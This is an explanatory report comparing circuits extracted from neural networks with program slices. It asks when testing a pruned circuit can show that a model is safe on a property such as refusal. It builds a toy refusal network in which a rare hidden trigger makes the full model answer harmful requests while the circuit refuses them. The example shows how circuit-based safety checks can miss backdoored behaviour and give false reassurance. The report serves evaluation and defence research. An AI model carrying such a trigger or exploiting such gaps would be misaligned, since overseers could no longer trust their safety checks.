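# When a Pruned Circuit Can Stand In for a Neural Network on a Safety Property

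## How a circuit is cut out of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Even the people who built the network cannot look this up, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs come out right, and nobody records what any particular weight is for. So researchers usually begin with one behaviour. They search for the part of the network that carries it out, called a circuit, and study that part in place of the whole.

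Substituting a circuit for the network can go wrong. If the behaviour is a point of grammar, a rough match between the two may be good enough. It is much less clear that a rough match will do when the claim is that a model never helps with some kind of dangerous request. Software engineers have made a similar substitution, called program slicing, since the 1980s. They cut a program down to the statements that affect one chosen point, and they can state exactly what the smaller program preserves. For circuits, researchers usually report a score for how closely the circuit matches the network instead.

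### The network as a graph

Researchers can draw a network's computation as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge from node u to node v whenever v uses the result of u. The graph has no cycles. The researcher chooses how much of the computation each node covers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes graphs whose nodes are large components or single neurons, and graphs with a separate node for each position in the text. This choice limits what the researcher can find, because a circuit made of large components doesn't show which neurons inside them matter.

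Nearly all the networks in this report are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel between layers. Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another, so an early word in a sentence can affect the prediction at its end. MLP layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher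 a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities.

Each component only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in the tenth layer therefore receives the output of a head in the second layer directly, as one term of that sum, and the graph has an edge between them despite the seven layers in between.

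This produces many edges. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that circuit researchers still use as their standard test model, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Every head takes three separate inputs from the stream: a query and a key, which together determine the positions the head draws on, and a value, which determines what it carries over. If each input has its own edge from every earlier component, 31,320 edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total, 32,491. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.88 million edges for CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger.

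### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from one small grammar task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

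Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. They then traced the behaviour back from the logits to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before, others use that signal to shift attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. A few other heads have supporting roles.

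Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads and left every MLP layer running as normal. Their circuit is small relative to the set of heads, but it also relies on the MLP layers, a large part of the network that they did not try to remove.

### Switching off the complement

Testing whether 26 heads are enough requires running the model without the others. The full model is the complete network, before any part is removed or replaced, and the complement is everything in the full model that is not in the circuit. Researchers remove the complement's influence by ablation, which means they run the model but overwrite the complement's activations (the values its components compute) so that these no longer carry information about the input. They overwrite the complement instead of deleting it because the remaining components still take a vector as input along every edge. The replacement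 is usually one of three values.

The simplest replacement value is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. A component whose output stays near 5 on every input may act as a constant for later components, and setting it to zero removes that constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected a cause of this kind.

A second option is the mean, the component's average activation over some set of prompts. Averaging keeps what the prompts share and removes what varies between them. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Their ablated heads could still carry the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name had appeared earlier.

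The third option is to take the activation from a run on another prompt, which researchers call the corrupted prompt. In the version of IOI that Hanna and colleagues use, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as the next word. Conmy and colleagues prefer this option, known as resample ablation or an interchange intervention, and cite the argument that zeros and averages can push a model into states far from any it would normally reach. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that swapping activations between two prompts affects only what differs between them. For example, swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that process the landmark, but doesn't affect those that detect English text. Miller,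 Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that changing the replacement value can change a circuit's score considerably.

When the circuit is a set of edges, Hanna and colleagues state the procedure exactly. First run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output $z'_u$ of every node u. Then run it on the ordinary prompt, but give each node v the input

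$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \big),$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge e from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit, this is just the full model on the ordinary prompt. With no edges in it, it is the full model on the corrupted prompt. In between, $z_u$ stands for the output of u in the current run, and u may itself have received some corrupted inputs, so errors can build up along the way. That is as it should be, since the test concerns the circuit as a working whole.

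Under a fixed rule of this kind, a circuit is a function that takes a prompt x and returns logits. We can write it as C(x), and the full model as M(x). But C(x) depends on the ablation as well as on the edges, and no further fact determines which subgraph is "the" circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the outcome varies with how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures the match.

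### How the edges get chosen

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, over many rounds of experiments. Most later work uses an algorithm to search for the circuit. Testing every subset of 32,491 edges is infeasible, so each algorithm uses a shortcut, and four such shortcuts are common.

ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time and discarding it if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate, for all edges at once, the effect of ablating each one, and keeps the edges with the largest estimates. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages those gradients over several blends of the corrupted and the ordinary prompt, because a gradient taken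 at a single point can be close to zero even when the edge matters. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge an adjustable value between 0 (off) and 1 (on), tunes all the values together so that few edges stay on while the predictions stay close to the full model's, and then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

The resulting circuits can be very small. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later end year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit-finding methods across four tasks and four language models, and a version of EAP-IG did best on average.

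All four methods need someone to supply the prompts first. An edge survives because it made a difference on those prompts, under that ablation.

Researchers must also choose whether to rank edges by the signed effect or by its absolute size. Some components push against the behaviour under study. In the IOI experiments, for instance, Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the logit of the correct name. Ranking edges by how much they help leaves such components out. Hanna and colleagues note that the resulting circuit performs better on the task but lacks parts that matter through their negative effect, so they rank edges by absolute size. Mueller and colleagues observe that the literature uses "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the parts that improve performance and finding all the parts that affect it. The second aim is surely the relevant one for a safety argument, because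 one would want to know about any component that works against refusal.

### Scores for the match

A faithfulness score measures how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's on a set of prompts, under a stated ablation. Hanna and colleagues hold that faithfulness is what justifies studying the circuit at all. Three faithfulness scores are in common use.

The first is the percentage of logit difference recovered. Write $m(M)$ for the full model's average logit difference between the correct and the incorrect answer, and $m(C)$ for the circuit's. The score is

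$$100 \times \frac{m(C)}{m(M)}.$$

For the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, $m(C)$ fell short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87%.

The second score allows for the fact that a model with everything ablated may not come out at zero. Let $m(\varnothing)$ be the logit difference of the empty circuit, in which the whole graph is complement. The normalised score is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

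It equals 0 when the circuit does only as well as the empty one and 1 when the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a circuit scores above 1 if it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, and below 0 if it does worse than the empty circuit.

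The two scores nearly agree when the corrupted prompt leaves both answers equally likely, because $m(\varnothing)$ is then close to zero. They differ when the corrupted prompt makes the wrong answer more likely. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3, the circuit's is 2 and the empty circuit's is −3. The first score is then 67%, while the second is 5/6, or about 83%. A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

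Both of these scores look at two logits and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. A circuit could get the gap between "Mary" and "John" exactly right and still put most of its probability on "the". The third score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big)=\sum_y M(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{M(y\mid x)}{C(y\mid x)},$$

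where $M(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token y after prompt x, and $C(y\mid x)$ is the circuit's. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit as they separate, so here a low number is good. Researchers normally average it over the prompts, and some then rescale it so that it reads like the other scores, as *MechRL* (2026) does.

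There is no agreed minimum score for a circuit. Rai and colleagues describe the usual practice as taking the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, generally 80% or more. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges. Circuits for safety behaviours now get similar scores. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) extracts circuits for refusal, the behaviour of declining a request, and scores them on the logits for refusing at the end of the prompt. A search that split the model at its fifteenth layer reached 70% with 2,699 edges and 86% with 10,699. A search over the whole model needed 21,605 edges to match that 86%. It therefore makes sense to ask what we can conclude about refusal from a score like 86%.

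### A refusal network with two hidden units

That question is easier to handle with a network small enough to check by hand. The network below is invented for this purpose and is far simpler than anything in a language model.

It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Input $x_1$ is 1 when a request is harmful. Input $x_2$ is 1 when the request contains a rare trigger, say an odd string of characters that almost never turns up in ordinary use. Between input and output sit two hidden units,

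$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The model refuses when $u-2v$ is above 0, and otherwise it answers. Unit u responds to harmful requests. Unit v responds only when a request is both harmful and carries the trigger, and then it outweighs u.

If u is the circuit, then v is the complement and is replaced with zero, so the circuit refuses whenever u alone is above 0. There are only four possible inputs.

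| Harmful ($x_1$) | Trigger ($x_2$) | u | v | $u-2v$ | Full model | Circuit {u}, with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | answers | answers |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | answers | answers |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuses | refuses |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | answers | refuses |

The circuit matches the full model on three of the four inputs because v is already zero on those three, so setting it to zero changes nothing. The two differ only on the harmful request with the trigger, which the circuit refuses and the full model answers.

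Let m be $u-2v$, which is 0 for the empty circuit. On a harmful request without the trigger, both the full model and the circuit give 1, so the normalised score is a perfect 1. On a harmful request with the trigger, the full model gives −1 and the circuit still gives 1, so the score is −1, which clearly reveals the mismatch. But the trigger is rare, and the mismatch shows up only if someone tests a prompt that contains it. The search for a circuit can miss the trigger's effect for the same reason. Suppose a researcher collects harmful requests without the trigger and uses harmless ones as the corrupted prompts. Unit v is then zero in every run, so the edge from v to the output never makes a difference, and each of the four methods above could therefore drop it.

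The researcher would have a circuit that is simple, easy to understand and perfectly faithful on every prompt in the collection. They could correctly conclude from it that the circuit refuses every harmful request, even though the full model does not. What can they conclude about the model from the circuit?

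## What a program slice guarantees

The same question has an exact answer for a program and its slice. Weiser observed in *Program Slicing* (1981) that programmers looking for an error start from the wrong behaviour, work back to the code that could have produced it, and ignore the rest. Weiser proposed slicing as a way for a computer to do this and return the relevant code as a smaller program that still runs.

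The slicing criterion, chosen before the program is sliced, specifies the behaviour that the slice must preserve. It is a pair (i, V), where i is a statement of the program and V is a set of its variables. Weiser compared it to a window through which an observer notes the values of the variables in V each time the program is about to execute statement i. If i is inside a loop, the observer records a sequence of values.

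### A seven-line program

Suppose a program reads a request and a mode, and sets `allow` to 1 if the request may go through.

```
1  read(req, mode)
2  allow = 0
3  log = req + 1
4  if mode == 7 then
5      allow = 1
6  print(log)
7  print(allow)
```

Suppose we only care about permission. The slicing criterion is then (7, {allow}), the value of `allow` when the program reaches line 7.

One obvious way to find the relevant lines is to trace where that value came from. In *The Semantics of Program Slicing* (1988), Reps and Yang define a data dependence as holding when one statement sets a variable, another uses it, and the program can get from the first to the second without setting the variable again in between. Lines 2 and 5 both set `allow`, and either value can survive until line 7, so line 7 has a data dependence on each of them. Lines 2 and 5 don't use any variables, so the search stops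 there, leaving only lines 2, 5 and 7.

```
2  allow = 0
5  allow = 1
7  print(allow)
```

This program prints 1 in every mode, while the original prints 1 only in mode 7. So the reduced program is wrong in every mode except 7, even though it contains every statement that assigns a value to `allow`. The mistake can also go the other way. If we swap the constants in lines 2 and 5, the original lets everything through except in mode 7, and the reduced program lets nothing through.

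The slice is still missing the test on line 4. The test sets no variable, so no other line can have a data dependence on it. But it decides whether line 5 runs, a relation called control dependence. If we also follow control dependence, line 5 adds line 4 to the slice, and line 4 adds line 1 because the test uses `mode`.

```
1  read(req, mode)
2  allow = 0
4  if mode == 7 then
5      allow = 1
7  print(allow)
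```

This slice is correct because it prints the same value of `allow` as the original on every input. Lines 3 and 6 are gone, so the slice can't be used to learn anything about `log`. Slicing deletes only complete statements, so line 1 stays whole even though `req` is no longer used.

### Slicing as a walk through a graph

In a program this short, indentation shows which lines a test controls. Real programs also contain jumps and early exits, so they need a more general definition. Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (1987), gave the one that became standard. They say that a node Y post-dominates a node X if every path from X to the end of the program passes through Y. Then Y is control dependent on X if both of these hold:

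1. There is a path from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node strictly between them.
2. Y does not post-dominate X.

Y is control dependent on X if one branch out of X always leads to Y and another may not. Line 5 is control dependent on line 4 because it runs only when line 4's test succeeds. Lines 6 and 7 run whether or not the test succeeds, so they are not control dependent on it.

The idea is older than slicing. Chalupa, Klaška and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Computation of Strong Control Dependencies*, trace it to a 1977 paper by Denning and Denning, who wanted to certify that information in a program flows only where a security policy permits. They needed it because information can flow without being copied. In the example, anyone who sees the program print a 1 for `allow` learns that the mode was 7, although no statement copies `mode` into `allow`.

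Ferrante and colleagues put both kinds of dependence into one program dependence graph, whose nodes are statements and tests. They designed it for compilers, but it also makes slicing simple. Reps and Yang define the slice for a node s as every node from which some chain of data and control dependences leads to s. A computer can find these nodes by starting at s and following the edges backwards, so the result is often called a backward slice. In the example, the walk goes from line 7 to lines 2 and 5, from 5 to 4, and from 4 to 1. Lines 3 and 6 are not in the slice because no edge leads from them to any line in it.

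The set of statements that such a walk produces contains everything its members depend on. *A Theory of Slicing for Probabilistic Control-Flow Graphs* (Amtoft and Banerjee, 2017) calls such a set closed under dependence. The slice for two criteria together is the union of their separate slices. For example, the slice for `log` at line 6 consists of lines 1, 3 and 6, and its union with the slice for `allow` is the whole program.

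### The exact statement

Weiser defines a slice by its behaviour alone, without mentioning dependence. A later paper also called *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) states the definition in terms of state trajectories. The state trajectory of a run lists the statements the program executes, in order, each paired with the values of all variables just before it executes. The projection of a trajectory T onto the criterion (i, V), written $\mathrm{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T)$, keeps only the entries for statement i and, within them, only the values of the variables in V.

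A program S is a slice of P on the criterion (i, V) if it meets two conditions. First, one can obtain S from P by deleting zero or more statements. Second, whenever P halts on an input with trajectory T, S also halts on that input, with a trajectory T′ such that

$$\mathrm{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T) = \mathrm{Proj}_{(i',V)}(T').$$

Here i′ is just i if the slice still contains that statement, and otherwise the nearest later statement that it does contain.

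The equality must hold exactly, on every input for which P halts. A reduced program that gives the wrong value of `allow` only in mode 7 is therefore not a slice. This is the strict, static definition. There are looser ones, such as the dynamic slices in *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988), which need to be correct only for chosen inputs. The guarantee covers only the variables in V at statement i. It is easy to satisfy if size doesn't matter, because every program is a slice of itself.

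The definition concerns behaviour, but the graph records only which statements may affect which, so connecting them requires a proof. Reps and Yang gave one for a small language with assignments, conditionals and while loops. Their Slicing Theorem is slightly stronger than Weiser's definition requires. If P halts, then the slice halts too, and the two compute the same sequence of values at every statement in the slice, not only at the criterion. In the example, this means the test on line 4 comes out the same way in the slice as in the original. Someone who reads the slice to learn how the program decides is therefore reading steps the program takes.

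Their proof is long, but the main idea is short. Suppose that the original halts on some input, and look for the earliest point at which the two runs differ at a statement in the slice. There are two ways in which they could differ:

- A statement could read a different value of some variable x in the two runs. But the statement that last set x must be in the slice, by data dependence, and at that earlier point the two runs still agreed.
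- One run could execute a statement that the other skips. But the test that decided this must be in the slice, by control dependence, and it used the same values in both runs, so it went the same way.

Neither can happen, so the runs never differ. Both cases rely on the slice being closed under dependence. If one dependence is missing, the argument fails at that point, as it did when we left out the test on `mode`.

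The argument also relies on the original program halting. Otherwise, the original might get stuck in code that the slice leaves out and never reach the next statement in the slice.

### Programs that never finish

To see this happen, insert a loop between lines 5 and 6 of the example.

```
   while req < 0 do
       log = log + 1
```

The loop never changes `req`, so it runs forever when `req` is negative. It doesn't change `allow` either. Line 7 comes after the loop on every path to the end of the program, so it is not control dependent on the loop's test under Ferrante and colleagues' definition. The slice for `allow` therefore leaves the loop out and is the same as before. On the input req = −1, mode = 7, the slice prints 1, while the original prints nothing and never stops.

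Weiser's guarantee still holds, because it applies only to inputs on which the original program halts. Weiser considered requiring the same behaviour on all inputs but decided in 1981 that this was too strict. A slicer would then have to know that a piece of code always finishes before leaving it out. No algorithm can determine this for arbitrary programs, because the halting problem is unsolvable.

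A cautious slicer can avoid this difficulty by keeping every loop that might not finish. Chalupa and colleagues work with non-termination sensitive control dependence, which does this by counting infinite paths as well as finite ones. A statement depends on a test if one way out of the test is certain to reach the statement and another can avoid it, possibly by going round a loop forever. Under this definition, line 7 does depend on the loop's test, so the test joins the slice. This can make slices larger than necessary, because the slicer can keep loops that always finish in practice.

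Chalupa and colleagues also found that the original algorithm for computing these dependences was wrong, although its inventors had published a proof of its correctness. On a graph with six nodes, it could miss one dependence and report another that did not exist, depending on the order in which it processed the nodes. A missed dependence is serious because it can make a slicer delete a statement that matters.

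Reps and Yang offer a different remedy. Their Termination Theorem states that if several slices together make up the whole program and all of them halt on some input, the program also halts on that input. In the example, the slice for `log` contains the loop and doesn't halt on req = −1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the program halts on that input. Someone who ran only the slice for `allow` would not discover this.

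Removing a loop can also distort statistics. Amtoft and Banerjee describe a program that sets x to 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, then enters an endless loop if x is at least 2, and otherwise returns x. A slice on x without the loop returns each of the four numbers a quarter of the time, while the original only ever returns 0 or 1. The two agree about x on every run where the original halts, but the slice would put the probability of returning 3 at one quarter when it is actually zero. Amtoft and Banerjee therefore set stricter conditions for slicing probabilistic programs. The slicer can remove a loop only when the loop finishes with probability 1 or when its effect on which runs finish is independent of the variable of interest.

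### Soundness, precision and the smallest slice

A method is sound if its positive verdicts are always true of the original system. A slicer's verdict is that the statements it removes make no difference at the criterion, so the slicer is sound if this is true every time. A sound slicer can still be imprecise, meaning that it keeps many statements it could safely have removed. In a safety argument, imprecision means that someone has to read or check more code than necessary, whereas unsoundness can make the conclusion false.

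Slicers are imprecise because a dependence in the graph means only that one statement may affect another. Ferrante and colleagues point out that determining the exact conditions under which a statement runs is an unsolvable problem, as is determining exactly which values reach it. What an analysis can do is include all the possibilities. Mastroeni and Zanardini (2016), in *Abstract Program Slicing*, give a simple case of what this costs. Their program ends with

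```
d = 2*c + b + a - a
```

and the criterion is the final value of `d`. A standard slicer keeps the statement that sets `a`, because `a` appears on the right-hand side, even though it cancels out. A method that takes account of the arithmetic can drop it. If we only want to know whether `d` is even or odd, the statement that changes `c` can go as well, since 2c is always even. Mastroeni and Zanardini call the result an abstract slice. Asking for less can therefore make a correct slice smaller, and many safety questions ask for little, such as whether `allow` is ever 1.

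If a sound dependence graph has no path from one statement to another, the first has no effect on the second, but a path does not prove that it does. *HORSTIFY* (Holler, Biewer and Schneidewind, 2023) shows this error in Securify, a security tool that analyses smart contracts, which are programs that manage money on the Ethereum blockchain. Securify checks, among other properties, that for every storage location there is at least one caller who cannot write to it. The paper gives a contract that multiplies the caller's address by zero and allows the write if the result equals zero. The test always succeeds, so anyone can write. But because the caller's address appears in the test, Securify classified the outcome as determined by the caller and reported that the contract was compliant.

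Weiser proved in 1984 that no slicer can always find the smallest slice. The proof uses a program like this one, where the third line stands for any code that doesn't involve `x`.

```
1  read(x)
2  if x then
       some other code
3      x = 1
4  else x = 2
5  write(x)
```

The criterion here is the value of `x` at line 5. If the other code always finishes, line 3 affects what the program writes, so every slice must contain it. If the other code never finishes, the program doesn't halt on any input that reaches that code. The guarantee doesn't cover those inputs, so the smallest slice leaves line 3 out. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice would therefore determine whether the other code halts, which no algorithm can do for arbitrary code.

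A program may have more than one smallest slice. If it sets `x` to 1 twice in a row, we can delete either statement but not both, and the guarantee doesn't determine which.

A computer can find the smallest set of statements that contains the criterion and is closed under dependence by walking backward from the criterion. Finding a smaller slice requires knowing what the statements compute. Beckert, Bormer and colleagues (2019), in *Using Relational Verification for Program Slicing*, therefore use relational verification, a family of techniques for proving that two programs behave alike. Once there is such a proof, it doesn't matter how the smaller program was found.

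Sound slices are often fairly large. According to *Sliced Slices* (2014), empirical studies put the average static slice, which is correct for every input, at about 30% of the program. Weiser's 1984 paper reports an early trial on 19 student-written compilers of 500 to 900 executable statements each. Slicing them on all their output statements took about 36 hours of computing time. On average, only about nine statements per compiler belonged to no slice. Most were empty subroutines or loops that computed statistics the program never printed.

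### Checking a slice in place of the program

Even a slice of 30% can save a lot of work in formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a specification. Verification tools often fail on large programs, and a slice gives them less code to analyse. In *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization*, Fathi, Purandare and colleagues (2026) tested this with six tools that try to determine whether a program halts. One of their examples has three nested loops, two of which never end. On the full program, two tools gave the right answer, three reached no conclusion, and one wrongly reported that the program halts. When Fathi and colleagues made a separate slice for each loop, five tools reached the right conclusion about the program, and the one that had been wrong reached no conclusion. Across all 117 programs in the study, the benefits were mixed, depending on the tool and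 the program. Each slice preserves the behaviour of one chosen loop, and Fathi and colleagues warn against treating it as equivalent to the whole program.

What a tool's verdict on a slice implies about the program is a separate question from whether the tool copes better with the slice. Léchenet, Kosmatov and Le Gall (2017) examined the first question in *Cut branches before looking for bugs*. Weiser's guarantee doesn't settle it, because the guarantee covers only runs that end normally. Someone checking a program for errors can't assume that its runs end normally, because that is part of what they are checking.

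Keeping every statement that might fail and every loop that might not finish would restore the guarantee, but the slices would be too large to be of much use. Léchenet and colleagues instead keep the slices small and prove a weaker property, an approach they call relaxed slicing. According to their companion site, *Relaxed Slicing*, the steps that the program takes at the statements in the slice form a prefix of the steps that the slice takes on the same input. So the slice does everything the program does at those statements, in the same order and with the same values, but it may continue after the program has crashed or become stuck. If the program ends without an error, the two sequences of steps are equal.

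The slice repeats every step the program takes through the statements they share, but it may carry on past the point where the program hits an error or an endless loop in code that the slice leaves out. If no statement in the slice fails on any input, those statements never fail in the program either, because the slice would have failed at the same step. If the slice does fail on some input, the failure may come after the point where the program got stuck or stopped, in which case the program never reaches it.

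A longer version of the permission program shows every case. It uses assertions, statements that stop the program with an error if a condition is false. The assertion on line 9 requires that the program never grant permission.

```
1  read(req, mode)
2  allow = 0
3  assert req != 0
4  log = 100 / req
5  while req < 0 do
6      log = log + 1
7  if mode == 7 then
8      allow = 1
9  assert allow == 0
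```

The slice for line 9 consists of lines 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9.

| req | mode | Slice | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | no error | no error |
| 5 | 7 | fails at line 9 | fails at line 9 |
| 0 | 7 | fails at line 9 | fails at line 3 |
| −1 | 7 | fails at line 9 | never finishes |
| 0 | 3 | no error | fails at line 3 |

In the third and fourth rows, the slice exposes a violation that the program never reaches on that input. This is still useful, because something is wrong with the program on that input, and running it with a time limit will usually show what. In the last row, the slice runs without error but doesn't contain line 3, so its success is no evidence about line 3. Showing that no assertion in the program can fail requires a set of error-free slices that together contain every assertion.

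No row shows line 9 failing in the program but not in the slice, because that cannot happen. A proof that line 9 holds in the slice for every input therefore also shows that it holds in the program. Léchenet and colleagues checked their proofs of these results with Coq, software that verifies each step of a proof, so the results are much less likely to contain the kind of mistake that Chalupa and colleagues found.

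*Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025) distinguishes kinds of program slice by their uses. If a verification-witnessing slice meets its specification, so does the original program. For a verification-preserving slice the implication is reversed, so the slice meets its specification whenever the original does. Showing that a program is safe by checking its slice requires a verification-witnessing slice, because a slice that is only verification-preserving could pass every check while the original fails.

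## What it means for a circuit to stand in for a model on a harmful behaviour

The same requirement applies to circuits. A safe circuit shows that a model is safe only if the circuit cannot pass a safety test that the model fails. Researchers studying refusal and jailbreaking have mostly shown other things, such as that a circuit can refuse by itself or that the model stops refusing without it. Even if a circuit has both properties, testing it can give the wrong verdict about the model.

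### Two directions of substitution

Start with a set D of prompts that the safety claim covers and a harm predicate, a rule that decides whether a given response to a given prompt is harmful. Let M(x) and C(x) now stand for the full responses that the model and the circuit give to a prompt x, and assume for the moment that each gives the same response every time. The prompts on which they do harm form two sets:

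$$B_M=\{x\in D : M(x)\text{ is harmful}\},\qquad B_C=\{x\in D : C(x)\text{ is harmful}\}.$$

The model has the safety property when $B_M$ is empty. We can conclude this from a harmless circuit if $B_M\subseteq B_C$, meaning that the circuit is harmful on every prompt where the model is. To conclude from a harmful circuit that the model is harmful, we need the reverse, $B_C\subseteq B_M$. Either can hold without the other. Each prompt falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the model is harmful on it and whether the circuit is.

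| | Circuit harmful | Circuit safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Model harmful** | both harmful | false reassurance |
| **Model safe** | false alarm | both safe |

The condition $B_M\subseteq B_C$ rules out false reassurance, and $B_C\subseteq B_M$ rules out false alarms. False alarms are much easier to catch. When the circuit gives a harmful response, anyone can run the full model on the same prompt to check whether its response is also harmful. A false reassurance gives no reason to run that check, because the circuit's response looks harmless.

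If harm means answering a harmful request, then in the refusal network with two hidden units, $B_M$ contains one input, the harmful request with the trigger, and $B_C$ is empty. So the circuit gives no false positives, but it misses the model's only harmful response.

For programs, *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* defines both directions. An error-witnessing slice violates the specification on at least one input, and the original program also violates it on every such input, which corresponds to $B_C\subseteq B_M$. If a verification-witnessing slice meets the specification, so does the original program. The paper's example shows why such a slice should be harder to verify than the program. A network sends a packet by one of two routes, chosen by a coin toss. One route never loses the packet and the other loses it 0.05% of the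 time, and the goal is to show that at least 99% of packets arrive. The slice leaves out the coin toss and requires 99% on each route separately. This requirement is stricter, so proving it also proves the original claim.

By that definition, a slice that fails its specification is trivially verification-witnessing, because the condition applies only to slices that pass. The paper sets such slices aside as unhelpful. The same problem arises with a circuit that complies with every harmful request. It never passes a safety check, so it can't give false reassurance, but it also can't be used to show that a model is safe.

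The paper also shows how to tell the direction of the errors in advance from what the slicer removes. Removing an assertion can only make a program easier to verify, so any failure that remains was already in the original. Removing an assumption can only make it harder, so if the slice still passes, the original does too. The paper doesn't discuss neural networks, but the same reasoning works for the network with two hidden units. Unit v can only lower the refusal score $u-2v$, so removing it can only add refusals, and every resulting error is a false reassurance. Removing u instead leaves $-2v$, which is never above 0, so the remaining network answers everything and its errors are all false alarms. Researchers rarely know which way a component's effect runs in a language model, where one component might push towards refusal on some prompts and away from it on others.

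### Allowing for some errors

Nobody is likely to show that a circuit and a large language model never disagree, so a practical version needs probabilities. Suppose we draw prompts from D at random. Let $p_M$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities that the model and the circuit respond harmfully, r the probability of a false reassurance and a the probability of a false alarm. The cases where both are harmful count towards $p_M$ and $p_C$ alike, so

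$$p_M = p_C + r - a.$$

If r is at most some tolerance ε, then $p_M\le p_C+\varepsilon$. For example, if the circuit is never harmful and false reassurance occurs on at most 0.1% of prompts, the model is harmful on at most 0.1%. The tolerance has to be as small as the risk in question, because a 1% bound on false reassurance can't show that harm is rarer than 1%.

The formula also shows why comparing the two overall rates is not enough. If the model and the circuit are each harmful on 5% of prompts, r and a are equal, but both could be 0 or 5%. If both are 5%, the circuit is safe on every prompt where the model is harmful.

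Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful response on one run and a refusal on the next. Let $h_M(x)$ and $h_C(x)$ be the probabilities of a harmful response to the prompt x. The strict condition is then

$$h_M(x)\le h_C(x)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x\in D.$$

This protects against a user who picks the worst prompt on purpose, while a bound on the average over D does not.

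### Four claims about a circuit

Papers on circuits use words such as "faithful" and "complete" for several different claims, and it helps to keep four of them apart:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit can produce the behaviour while its complement is ablated.
- **Necessity:** the model loses the behaviour when someone ablates the circuit and leaves the complement running.
- **Agreement:** the circuit and the full model get the same verdict from the harm predicate on every prompt in D.
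- **Causal abstraction:** the circuit and the full model also agree after someone overwrites the same internal values in both.

Sufficiency and necessity together do not imply agreement. In the two-unit network, u alone refuses every harmful request, so it is sufficient for refusal. Without u the network refuses nothing, so u is also necessary. Yet the circuit and the model disagree on the harmful request with the trigger, which u alone refuses and the full network does not.

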